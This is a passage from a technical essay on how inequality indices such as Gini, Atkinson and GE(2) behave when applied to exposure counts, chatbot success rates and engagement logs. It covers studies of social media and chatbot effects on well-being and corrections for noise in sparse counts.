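Lender A is twice as unfair as lender B with the original scores, but lender B is less fair when the scores are 4, 5 and 6. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the values could be different and that the choice depends on the context. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) studied a general version, b = a(ŷ − y) + c, in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*. They found that a larger c relative to a lets a sample estimate the index for the whole population more closely, but that too large a value makes the index so small that unfairness is hard to notice. So no value of c is neutral, and two published index values are comparable only if they use the same c.

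The position of zero also affects how much each kind of error counts. Suppose ten applicants look identical to the lender and three of them would repay. Refusing everyone produces three errors and a GE(2) of 0.21, while approving everyone produces seven errors and a GE(2) of 0.04. The variance is 0.21 either way, but approval raises the mean, so the index rates it as more equal despite more than twice as many errors. Speicher and colleagues prove that the fairest classifier by this measure can be far less accurate than the most accurate one. That may be acceptable if a refused loan does much more harm than a default, but an operator should decide this deliberately rather than accept it as a side effect of the +1 in the benefit formula.

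To compare approval rates, Speicher and colleagues give everyone who is approved a score of 1 and everyone else 0. To compare accuracy, they give 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. They also note that a criminal defendant would always prefer the label "low risk", while society would prefer the correct label.

### Successes or failures

When an outcome has a ceiling, such as 100% correct answers, inequality in successes can differ from inequality in failures, as in the earlier example of the chatbot upgrade. Health economists have known this for decades and call the two attainment and shortfall. Choosing to measure one rather than the other can also reverse the ranking of two systems, as the table shows for a pair with two users each.

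| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 50% and 70% | 90% and 99% |
| Failure rates | 50% and 30% | 10% and 1% |
| Gini index of success rates | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gini index of failure rates | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Absolute Gini index (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.25 |
| Normalised Gini index | 0.21 | 0.43 |

System X is more unequal when measured by successes, but system Y is more unequal when measured by failures, because one of its users meets ten times as many failures as the other. The gap between the users is the same whichever rate the operator records, but the Gini index divides that gap by the mean of the recorded rate. The Gini index of failures therefore equals the Gini index of successes multiplied by the mean success rate and divided by the mean failure rate. As a system improves, its Gini index of failures tends to grow relative to its Gini index of successes.

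This also happens with real data. *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of a standard health questionnaire. Measuring ill health instead of health reversed the countries' inequality ranking on two of the eight. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises decision-makers to define the outcome the same way in both situations they compare, but this doesn't settle which definition to use.

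Two remedies give the same result whether they are computed from success rates or failure rates. One is the absolute Gini index, and the other, from *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025), divides the Gini index by the highest value it could take at the same mean. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the Gini index is highest when some users always succeed and the others always fail, and it then equals one minus the mean success rate. For system X this maximum is 0.40, so the normalised index is 0.083 divided by 0.40, or 0.21. The remedies rank the two systems differently in the table, where system X is more unequal on the absolute index and system Y is more unequal on the normalised one.

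Permanyer and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with hepatitis B vaccination in 152 countries, where average coverage rose from 4% in 1990 to 88% in 2012. The coefficient of variation, a relative measure, fell throughout, while the standard deviation, an absolute measure, rose and then fell. The normalised standard deviation stayed level at first and then fell. They also show that this normalisation does not work for the Atkinson index, and that GE(2) is the only generalized entropy index it works for. The Atkinson index is a particularly bad choice for measuring failures because it gives the most weight to the people with the lowest numbers, who are the best served when the numbers count failures.

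When each user has a single yes-or-no outcome, the normalised index always equals 1, whether the system fails one user in 100 or half of them. Permanyer and colleagues defend this on the ground that no transfer from a worse-off person to a better-off one could make either distribution more unequal. The ordinary Gini index here equals the share of users who failed, so an operator might as well report that share.

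Choosing whether to measure successes or failures requires judgment. Failures seem the better choice when each one does harm, as with wrong medical advice, and successes when the system provides something people would otherwise lack. For any outcome with a ceiling, publishing the index for both successes and failures, along with the mean, would let readers see whether the choice matters.

### Zeros

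If the smallest of the ten accounts drops from 1,000 impressions to none, the Gini index rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 rises from 0.21 to 0.27. At ε = 1 the Atkinson index rises from 0.36 to 1, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and it is also 1 at every higher ε. The mean log deviation becomes infinite. The mean log deviation and the Atkinson index at ε ≥ 1 each give the same result whether one account or nine receive no impressions, so they can't be used to distinguish a system that excludes one user from a system that excludes nearly everyone. The Theil index and GE(2) can handle zeros.

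Ratios of percentiles can also be undefined when some users' outcomes are zero. The 80/20 ratio divides the outcome of the user at the 80th percentile by that of the user at the 20th, so it can't be calculated if the user at the 20th has zero. On Twitter, Lazovich and colleagues could calculate it for impressions but not for likes, replies or any other engagement they counted, because at least a fifth of authors had received none. They set ε at 0.5 for the Atkinson index, partly for numerical stability. Saint-Jacques and colleagues tested their statistical method with values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99.

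Adding a small constant to everyone's count to deal with zeros makes the index depend heavily on the constant chosen. For the ten accounts with one zero, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 0.67 after adding one impression to each account, 0.59 after adding ten and 0.47 after adding 100. The choice of constant affects the result more than most changes to the software would. Dropping the zeros is no better, because it removes the users to whom a high ε is supposed to give the most weight. An operator with many zeros could instead report the share of users at zero separately, and use an index that accepts zeros to measure inequality across all users.

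### Choosing a number for a chatbot

The table shows four imaginary users of a chatbot over a month, with several numbers that its operator might record.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 0.44 |
| Refusals | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Share of messages refused | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Share answered wrongly | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 0.19 |
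| Share answered correctly | 50% | 65% | 70% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Rating, 1 to 5 stars | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |

The number of messages has a true zero, but a higher number does not reliably mean better service. Ana may have sent only ten because the chatbot solved her problem quickly or because she gave up on it. The raw count of refusals makes Dev look worst served, although the chatbot refused one in 20 of his messages and one in five of Ana's. Dividing refusals by messages corrects this, but the Gini index still depends on which share is measured. It is 0.25 for the share refused and 0.03 for the share not refused. A refusal can also be correct, for example if Ana asked for help breaking into a neighbour's email.

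Ratings are easy to collect but meet few of the requirements. Dev gives the lowest rating despite getting the highest share of correct answers, perhaps because he expects more. Storing the same star ratings as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would raise the index from 0.09 to 0.13.

The share of messages answered correctly comes closest to what the indices need, because it has a true zero and more is better. However, somebody has to mark the answers, and users can be compared only if they ask questions of similar difficulty, which an operator can arrange in a test but not in ordinary use. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, the operator should also report the index for messages refused or answered wrongly, which here is 0.21, twice the index for correct answers.

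Now suppose a fifth person, Eve, registered but never sent a message. Counting her raises the Gini index of messages from 0.44 to 0.55. Her shares of correct and wrong answers are undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. If the software records both shares as zero, Eve ranks as the worst-served user in the row for correct answers and the best-served in the row for wrong ones.

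## Whether exposure counts can stand for welfare

An operator with an impression count for every user can calculate any of the indices. To read the result as inequality of welfare, it must also assume that each user's welfare from the system equals their exposure multiplied by a constant that is the same for every user. Such a multiplication doesn't change the indices, so under this assumption, if the Gini index for exposure is 0.50, the Gini index for welfare is too.

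Exposure counts can stand for welfare only if each extra impression makes a user better off by as much as the last one did, everyone converts exposure into benefit in the same way, everyone needs the same amount of exposure, and the quality of what the system shows is constant. The table shows cases where these four conditions fail, using ten users who have between 1,000 and 20,000 impressions each. In the last two rows, the counts are of posts the users read, not views of their own posts.

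| Assumption about welfare | Welfare of the ten users, in order of exposure | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to exposure | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 10, 20 | 0.50 |
| Square root of exposure | 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.7, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0, 3.2, 4.5 | 0.26 |
| Biggest account gains a tenth as much per impression | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 10, 2 | 0.36 |
| Exposure matches each user's need | 1 for every user | 0.00 |
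| Two heaviest readers get worse posts | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.23 |
| Every post does harm | 24, 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 21, 21, 15, 5 | 0.13 |

If benefit is the square root of exposure, an author's first thousand views add more benefit than the twentieth thousand, and the Gini index of benefit is about half that of exposure. The two indices can also move in opposite directions, so the choice between them can affect the conclusion. In the earlier mixed case, where the two smallest accounts lost half their impressions, the Gini index of impressions falls from 0.50 to 0.47, while the Gini index of their square roots rises from 0.26 to 0.28.

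The third row shows a hypothetical case in which the biggest account belongs to a teenager whose jokes went viral and the others belong to small businesses. The teenager benefits as much as businesses with a tenth of the audience. Equal exposure can also hide unequal benefit. If all ten users had 5,000 impressions and half of them gained twice as much from each impression as the other half, the Gini index would be 0 for impressions and 0.17 for benefit.

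Users also need different amounts of exposure. A village choir may need to reach 1,000 people and a national charity 20,000. If all ten users reach exactly as many people as they need to, nobody is worse off than anybody else, even though the counts are unequal. Giving each user 5,000 impressions would cut the index for impressions to zero, but the charity would reach only a quarter of the people it needs to reach, and the next-largest account only half.

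For the fifth row, suppose half the posts in most users' feeds are worth reading, but only one in ten for the second-heaviest reader and one in twenty for the heaviest. The heaviest reader sees 20,000 posts and gets no more out of them than someone who sees 2,000. In the last row, everyone starts with 25 units of welfare and loses one for every thousand posts, as might happen in a feed full of scams. The most exposed user is then the worst off, and an operator who tried to reduce inequality by showing more posts to the least exposed users would hurt them.

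### Atkinson's shared function and Sen's objection

The Atkinson index allows for diminishing returns. In its usual derivation, social welfare is the sum of U(y) over all people, where y is a person's income and U is the same function for everyone. If benefit is the square root of impressions and the judge adds up the benefits, then ε is 0.5, and the index of 0.21 for the ten users measures the waste from dividing impressions unequally.

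The Atkinson index of impressions reflects how much redistributing them could raise total benefit. This is different from how unequal benefit is, as Amartya Sen pointed out in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), and the two can move in opposite directions. If benefit is proportional to impressions, the Gini index of benefit is 0.50, but ε and the Atkinson index are both 0 because no redistribution would raise the total. If benefit is the square root of impressions, its Gini index falls to 0.26, but the Atkinson index rises to 0.21.

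Sen's more basic objection is to using the same U for everyone. In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", Sen argued that people can lead very different lives with the same resources. A disabled person may need more money than others to get around equally well. Maximizing total welfare might mean giving that person less than others, since each dollar adds less to their welfare. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. Similarly, a chatbot answer in English is worth more to a fluent reader than to someone who needs a dictionary to read it, although the log records one answer for each.

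The objection particularly undermines the anonymity axiom, which treats users' outcomes as interchangeable. That is hard to defend unless a thousand impressions do as much for one user as for another. Economists partly address this by adjusting incomes for household size or the costs of disability. A platform could likewise divide each user's exposure by an estimate of their need, but the estimate would require information such as disability, age or first language, and the indices were attractive because they don't need such labels.

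### What engagement reveals about wants

Platforms usually infer what people want from what they do, which economists call revealed preference. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) takes each user's click-through rate as that user's utility and calculates a Gini index from it. In its simulation of five users and five items, a recommender trained on ordinary click logs won more total clicks than the alternative (2,916 against 2,484), but its two worst-served users received 14% of the utility, compared with 36% under the alternative. This disparity is serious if people click on what is good for them.

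They may not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two sides. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and at some point has had enough. The impulsive side goes on to the next post whenever the last one was tempting, whatever the reflective side would prefer. After each post the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive side takes over with probability p, which the model calls moreishness. A post is worth v on average while the reflective side wants it and nothing afterwards, and reading any post costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the expected session length T and net benefit S are:

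T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term of T counts the posts the user wanted, and the second counts those read on impulse. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and two readers each average ten posts per session. One wants all ten (q = 0.9, p = 0) and has a net benefit of 10. The other wants five and scrolls through five more (q = 0.8, p = 5/6), gaining 5 and losing 5 for a net benefit of 0. The Gini index is 0 for session length but 0.50 for net benefit, the highest value it can take for two people.

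A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell these readers apart, even if it wants to make both happy. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its posts, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. Making the posts any more moreish causes the user to quit. However, they give other cases in which tempting posts are also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together at least for a while. Their model shows that engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit, but it doesn't establish how often this happens on a real platform.

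In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users. They saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

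The engagement-ranked tweets scored slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favoured angry tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, even though it shows them political tweets they want less. The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the comparison covers one moment in early 2023. It also compares only averages, so an operator would still need to know whether the gap between what users engage with and what they want differs from user to user.

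### Taking social media away

A user can want to see a tweet without being better off for having seen it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's effect on well-being more directly by paying a randomly assigned group to deactivate it for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and their subjective well-being rose.

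In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for the Facebook group relative to its controls. The Instagram gain was 0.041, which did not pass the planned significance threshold after correction for the many outcomes tested.

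Both effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants spent all the time freed from Instagram, and most of the time freed from Facebook, on other phone apps, so the experiment compares these platforms with other apps more than with life offline. Even so, if losing access makes the average participant slightly happier, a high count of posts seen is a poor sign that a user is doing well.

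The averages may hide large differences. In analyses that were not planned in advance, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. These results might not replicate, but they are what one would expect if Sen is right that people derive different amounts of well-being from the same resource.

Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their own experimental data. The resulting estimates were wrong, and in no consistent direction. This is a good reason to be cautious about chatbot research, much of which compares heavy users with light ones.

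### Heavy chatbot use

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used generative AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A single survey can't show whether chatbots make people depressed or depressed people turn to chatbots. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it to search for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and using it for writing help or companionship with slightly more. An inequality index computed from message counts would treat all these uses alike.

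Following people over time helps, but only partly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used the service more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But all three were measured at the same time, so loneliness could have driven the chatbot use. Intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

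A randomised trial provides only correlational evidence about the effects of anything the researchers didn't randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. Participants were asked to talk for at least five minutes a day but otherwise chose how long, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for their loneliness and socialising at the start. This doesn't establish that talking longer caused these outcomes, because people whose month was going badly may have had more to talk about.

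Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model whose internal activity had been altered to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging, by 7 points out of 100, and participants were sadder to part from them. But compared with the colder versions, they were no more helpful and had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. So a chatbot's design can raise its appeal and people's attachment to it without making them any better off.

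The same experiment shows that the content of conversations matters as well as their number. On the same schedule of sessions, people assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Other products do some good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish, users became a little calmer relative to the control group, but their negative feelings didn't change.

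The closest test of the count itself as a stand-in for welfare is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the services in the users' browsers. Compared with one day, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and participants interacted with more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking other people for help again. Emotional state did not change significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which might have distorted the comparison, though a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

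When participants in an experiment stopped using a chatbot, the fall in their loneliness had practically no relation to the minutes per day they had reported beforehand. If time spent with a chatbot measured its effect on people, the heaviest users should have changed most. Loneliness did fall more among people with older accounts. This is one outcome over two weeks, and people may misjudge their own minutes, but it is direct evidence against using daily time as a stand-in for welfare, whether more use is assumed to help or harm.

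### Where exposure is income or opportunity

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who read posts or talk to chatbots. Authors, sellers and job-seekers differ because they want others to see them. Lazovich and colleagues note that revenue can depend directly on exposure for sellers on Amazon and eBay and artists on Spotify, and that people use Twitter to show their work while looking for a job. Ghosh and colleagues add that accounts with large audiences can sell advertising, and that many people value being heard for its own sake.

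If a platform pays every author the same rate per view, income from the platform is exactly as unequal as exposure, so both have a Gini index of 0.50. Under other payment rules, the two can differ. If the network paid only accounts with more than 5,000 impressions, just two of the ten users would earn anything, and the Gini index of their earnings across all ten would be 0.83. A job-seeker may need only one employer to see their profile, after which further views are worth little.

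Defenders of exposure counts can also reply that Sen's objection applies to income too, and economists still measure income inequality. In *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems* (2023), Do and Usunier treat exposure much as economists treat income. They assume that producers want views, and that an extra view is worth more to a producer with ten views than to one with 10 million. Their ranking method gives a bonus to items that have had little exposure. In simulations with music data, it made exposure more equal among producers with little loss in recommendation quality.

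Exposure is only partly comparable to income, because people can spend money on whatever they lack most, whereas an author can't exchange surplus impressions for childcare. A better defence of measuring exposure rests on the objection to concentrated attention in itself. For anyone who objects on those grounds, exposure is the right quantity to measure and doesn't need to be a proxy for welfare or anything else.

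### Better inputs and what they cost

An operator could divide each author's exposure by relevance, meaning how much readers want that author's posts. Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum proposed in 2018 that the attention people receive over many rankings should be proportional to their relevance. Dividing by relevance would reveal a problem that Do and Usunier describe, in which producers with slightly higher scores capture all the exposure. If two authors score 0.51 and 0.49 and the first gets every view, the ratios show that the gap in exposure is out of proportion to the gap in scores.

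The scores are easy to obtain because the ranking software already produces them, but they are circular. The software learns them from past clicks, and nobody clicks on posts they were never shown. If an author deserves a score of 4 and the software gives 2, then 2,000 impressions look like fair treatment. Independent ratings from readers would avoid this circularity, but someone would have to collect them for a great many posts. And an author's fair share of attention depends on the merit of the work, which may have little to do with how well off the author is.

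Task success suits chatbots better, although someone has to mark the answers. Strictly, the benefit is how much the user improves on what they would have managed alone. In the earlier example, Dev got 85% of answers correct and Ana 50%. If Dev would have reached 80% unaided and Ana 10%, the chatbot raised Ana's score by 40 percentage points and Dev's by only 5. Measuring this improvement requires a test without the chatbot. Task success also leaves out side effects, such as the lost contact with other people that Zhao and colleagues found among users who mostly wanted help with practical tasks.

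The obvious alternative is to ask people. The question that Milli and colleagues used can give the share of posts each reader wants to see, which is a suitable measure with a true zero. Asking takes readers' time, and non-response is a problem, as it is for questions about demographics. Sen warned that people who have long been deprived lower their expectations, so satisfaction surveys can make a bad service look better than it is. Giving people what they want may also harm others. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

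General well-being scales come closer to measuring welfare than exposure counts do, but they are harder to put into an index. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues write that emotional well-being is too broad for a single study, and they instead use four scales covering loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Scores like these have no true zero. Researchers often rescale them to an average of zero, as Allcott and colleagues did, and the Gini formula would then divide by zero.

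Willingness to pay does have a true zero. An operator can ask how much money users would accept to give up the service for a month, and then actually pay some of them so that users answer honestly. But the amounts depend on wealth and habit. If a nurse asks for $40 and a banker for $200, the Gini index is 0.33, though they might miss the service equally. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people valued Facebook less after a month without it. Paying people is also expensive. The 2020 deactivation payments would have come to about $2.1 million if everyone had complied.

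An inequality index needs a welfare figure for each user, and even a perfect experiment can't supply one. The welfare a user gets from a system is the difference between their life with it and their life without it, and nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time. Experiments estimate the average difference for a group. An operator can still use an experiment to check whether a count belongs in an index, by comparing how losing access affects people with high and low counts. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for daily minutes, in an experiment whose payments would have totaled about $40,000 if everyone had finished.

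## How random noise and short records inflate the indices

Even when a count is the right thing to measure, chance affects how many events a log records in a limited time. Suppose a social network shows every author's posts at the same average rate of one impression a day, and each impression arrives independently. The daily counts then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a constant rate. On a given day, about 37% of authors receive no impressions, 37% receive one, 18% receive two and 8% receive three or more. The Gini index of these counts is 0.52, slightly above the 0.50 of the earlier ten users, even though the system treats every author identically.

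Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, give the formula for a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

G = e^(−2λ) × [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most statistical software can compute. At a mean of ten impressions, the index falls to 0.18. For means above about five, it is close to 1/√(πλ), so halving it takes four times as many impressions per author. Adding authors doesn't lower the index, which would still be 0.52 for a network of a billion authors with a mean of one impression each.

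For identically treated users, the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 is 0.40 when the mean is one output per user and 0.03 when the mean is ten. At ε = 1 or above, a single user with no outputs produces the worst possible score, so a system that treats all users identically can get that score by chance. With a mean of ten, about five of every 100,000 users will receive nothing.

Some logs omit users who received nothing. *On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions* (2025) derives the Gini index for this case. The index is 0.25 when the underlying mean is one, so leaving out the zeros removes about half of the spurious inequality.

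### Why a longer log lowers the index

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. For identically treated users, half the variance divided by the squared mean is therefore:

GE(2) = λ ÷ (2λ²) = 1/(2λ)

This is 0.5 at a mean of one and 0.05 at a mean of ten. If users' true rates differ, the variance of their counts has two parts, the spread of the expected counts and the average Poisson noise around them. With a mean rate of r per day and a log of t days, dividing both parts by twice the squared mean gives, for a large population:

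GE(2) of the counts = GE(2) of the true rates + 1/(2rt)

The first term doesn't depend on the length of the log, while the second shrinks as t grows. The table shows the effect for a network that averages one impression per author per day. In the last column, half the authors have three times the rate of the other half, so the GE(2) of their true rates is 0.125.

| Length of log | Gini, equal rates | GE(2), equal rates | GE(2), unequal rates |
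|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.52 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 0.071 | 0.196 |
| 30 days | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| 365 days | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.126 |

An operator who compared one week's log with the following month's would see measured inequality fall by more than a quarter even if the system had not changed. Saint-Jacques and colleagues write that scale invariance makes the Atkinson index comparable across daily, weekly and monthly data. This holds in their example, a site where everyone has the same number of sessions every day, but real counts vary by chance. For the same reason, a quiet August will look more unequal than a busy December if the average user receives only a few outputs in either month. Ghosh and colleagues calculated their Gini index separately for each day of 2021, so some of its daily variation may reflect how many likes and retweets people gave that day.

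Success rates have the same problem. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering any user's question correctly and each user asks ten, some users will get ten correct answers and others six by chance. The true GE(2) is zero for both correct and wrong answers, but the measured value is about 0.0125 for the share answered correctly and 0.2, sixteen times as high, for the share answered wrongly.

### Noise in comparisons between groups

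Knowing everyone's group wouldn't remove the problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied summary measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, such as the gap between the best and worst group, the variance and the generalized entropy index. All six measures in common use or under consideration came out too high on average in their simulations. For the variance, they derive the size of the error exactly. If each group's measured accuracy equals its true accuracy plus independent noise, then on average:

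measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' scores

Small groups have noisier scores, so dividing the same people into more groups increases the error. A model's scores could therefore appear to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true variation is identical. The correction is to subtract an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance, and to report zero if the result is negative. For an accuracy of p measured on n people, the sampling variance is approximately p(1 − p)/n.

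A margin of error for the corrected figure requires a second correction. Analysts often calculate the margin with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the figure for each. Each new sample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data, so the amount to subtract roughly doubles. In simulations where every group had the same true accuracy, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance more than 99% of the time with both corrections, but never with one or none. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the intervals contained it 93–95% of the time with both corrections, 60–68% with one and 10–15% with none.

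Lum and colleagues also trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. The share of high earners it identified seemed to differ clearly by race and by age before correction, but after the double correction the data were compatible with no difference.

The same algebra applies to individual users if the operator treats each user as a group whose members are that user's messages. Because each user has so few messages, the operator should divide p(1 − p) by n − 1 instead of n, and must leave out anyone who sent only one message.

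### Removing the noise

If the counts are Poisson, the operator can correct GE(2) for noise by subtracting 1/(2 × mean count). In the table's one-day log with unequal rates, this gives 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, which is the GE(2) of the underlying rates.

Subtracting the value that equal rates would produce doesn't correct the Gini index, because the index doesn't split into a true part and a noise part. In the same one-day log, the Gini index is 0.57 and equal rates would produce 0.52. The difference is 0.05, but the Gini index of the true rates is 0.25.

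The subtraction also assumes that impressions arrive one at a time. If each post reaches 20 followers at once, chance determines the number of posts, and the noise in GE(2) is 20 times as large. At a mean of 100 impressions, the noise would be 0.1, and subtracting the Poisson figure of 0.005 would still leave 0.095.

A second remedy is to simulate equal treatment. The operator assigns all the outputs in the log to users at random, calculates the index, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real index is well above the simulated ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The method works for any index, and the operator can also hold each user's activity fixed, for instance by giving every message the same probability of refusal.

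Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, used this approach to test the claim that a few streets account for most of a city's crime. When they scattered 1,000 crimes at random over 1,000 streets, 7.5% of the streets had a quarter of the crimes. Counting only streets with at least one crime raised the figure to just 12%, compared with 25% if crime were perfectly even. They then subtracted the real percentage from the random one. If a quarter of a city's crimes occurred on 4% of its streets and random scattering would put them on 10%, the excess concentration is six percentage points. As the Gini example shows, such a difference can show that some real inequality exists, but it doesn't measure how much.

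A third remedy checks one part of the log against the other. Chalfin and colleagues describe a method by the criminologists John Hipp and Young-An Kim, who pick out the worst 5% of streets in one year and measure their share of crime in the next. Crime on streets that were just unlucky in the first year falls back to its usual level. But the result depends on persistence as well as concentration. If ten homicides occur on ten streets each year, the method gives 100% when the streets are the same in both years and 0% when they are all different, although homicide is equally concentrated within each year.

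An operator can largely avoid this inflation by splitting a log into odd and even days, so that both halves cover the same period. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the covariance between users' two counts reflects only their true rates. Dividing that covariance by twice the product of the two means estimates the GE(2) of those rates, without assuming a Poisson distribution. To keep the noise independent, a post that attracts views for several days should count entirely towards the day its author published it.

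### Corrections for sparse counts

Criminologists have worked on this problem because most streets have no crime in a given year. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, point out that five crimes can't be shared equally among ten places. Even if no place has more than one, the Gini index is 0.50. They rescale the index so that the most even division possible scores zero. With n places and c crimes, where c is smaller than n:

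G′ = 1 − (n/c)(1 − G)

Police in The Hague recorded 7,135 assaults on 14,375 street segments over three years. The correction lowers the Gini index for these assaults from 0.86 to 0.72. Break-ins were numerous enough to need no correction and had a Gini index of 0.73, so assaults seemed more concentrated only because they were rarer.

However, chance divides outputs much less evenly than the most even division possible. With as many outputs as users, the formula changes nothing, and the Gini index is still 0.52 when users are treated identically. When true rates are very unequal, the formula can instead understate the inequality. *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration* (Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues) found that it understated the concentration of homicide in Chicago by about half.

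Mohler and colleagues instead assume that each place has its own constant rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. They fit the resulting negative binomial distribution to the counts and calculate the Gini index or the Lorenz curve from the estimated rates, which removes the noise in the counts. In a typical year, the most affected 5% of Chicago's grid cells had about 35% of its homicides. The fitted model gives about 15%, close to the same method's result with all 17 years of data.

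The method assumes that events don't trigger one another. In a simulation where each event quickly set off others, the top 5% of places had 22% of the underlying risk, but the method estimated 52% from 2,500 events. Removing the events that were probably triggered lowered the estimate to 29%. Social network data probably has the same problem, because people who see a post share it, which leads to more views.

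### Few users and huge accounts

Having too few outputs per user pushes an index up, but having too few users usually pushes it down. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed the downward bias for three common income distributions and warned that it distorts comparisons between subsamples of different sizes. The usual remedy is to multiply the Gini index by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of users. This gives Gini's 1914 ratio and makes almost no difference with thousands of users. Vila and Saulo prove that the adjusted index is correct on average for gamma-distributed outcomes but not for Poisson counts. For Poisson counts, they estimate the remaining error and subtract it. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) offers a more refined adjustment for small surveys.

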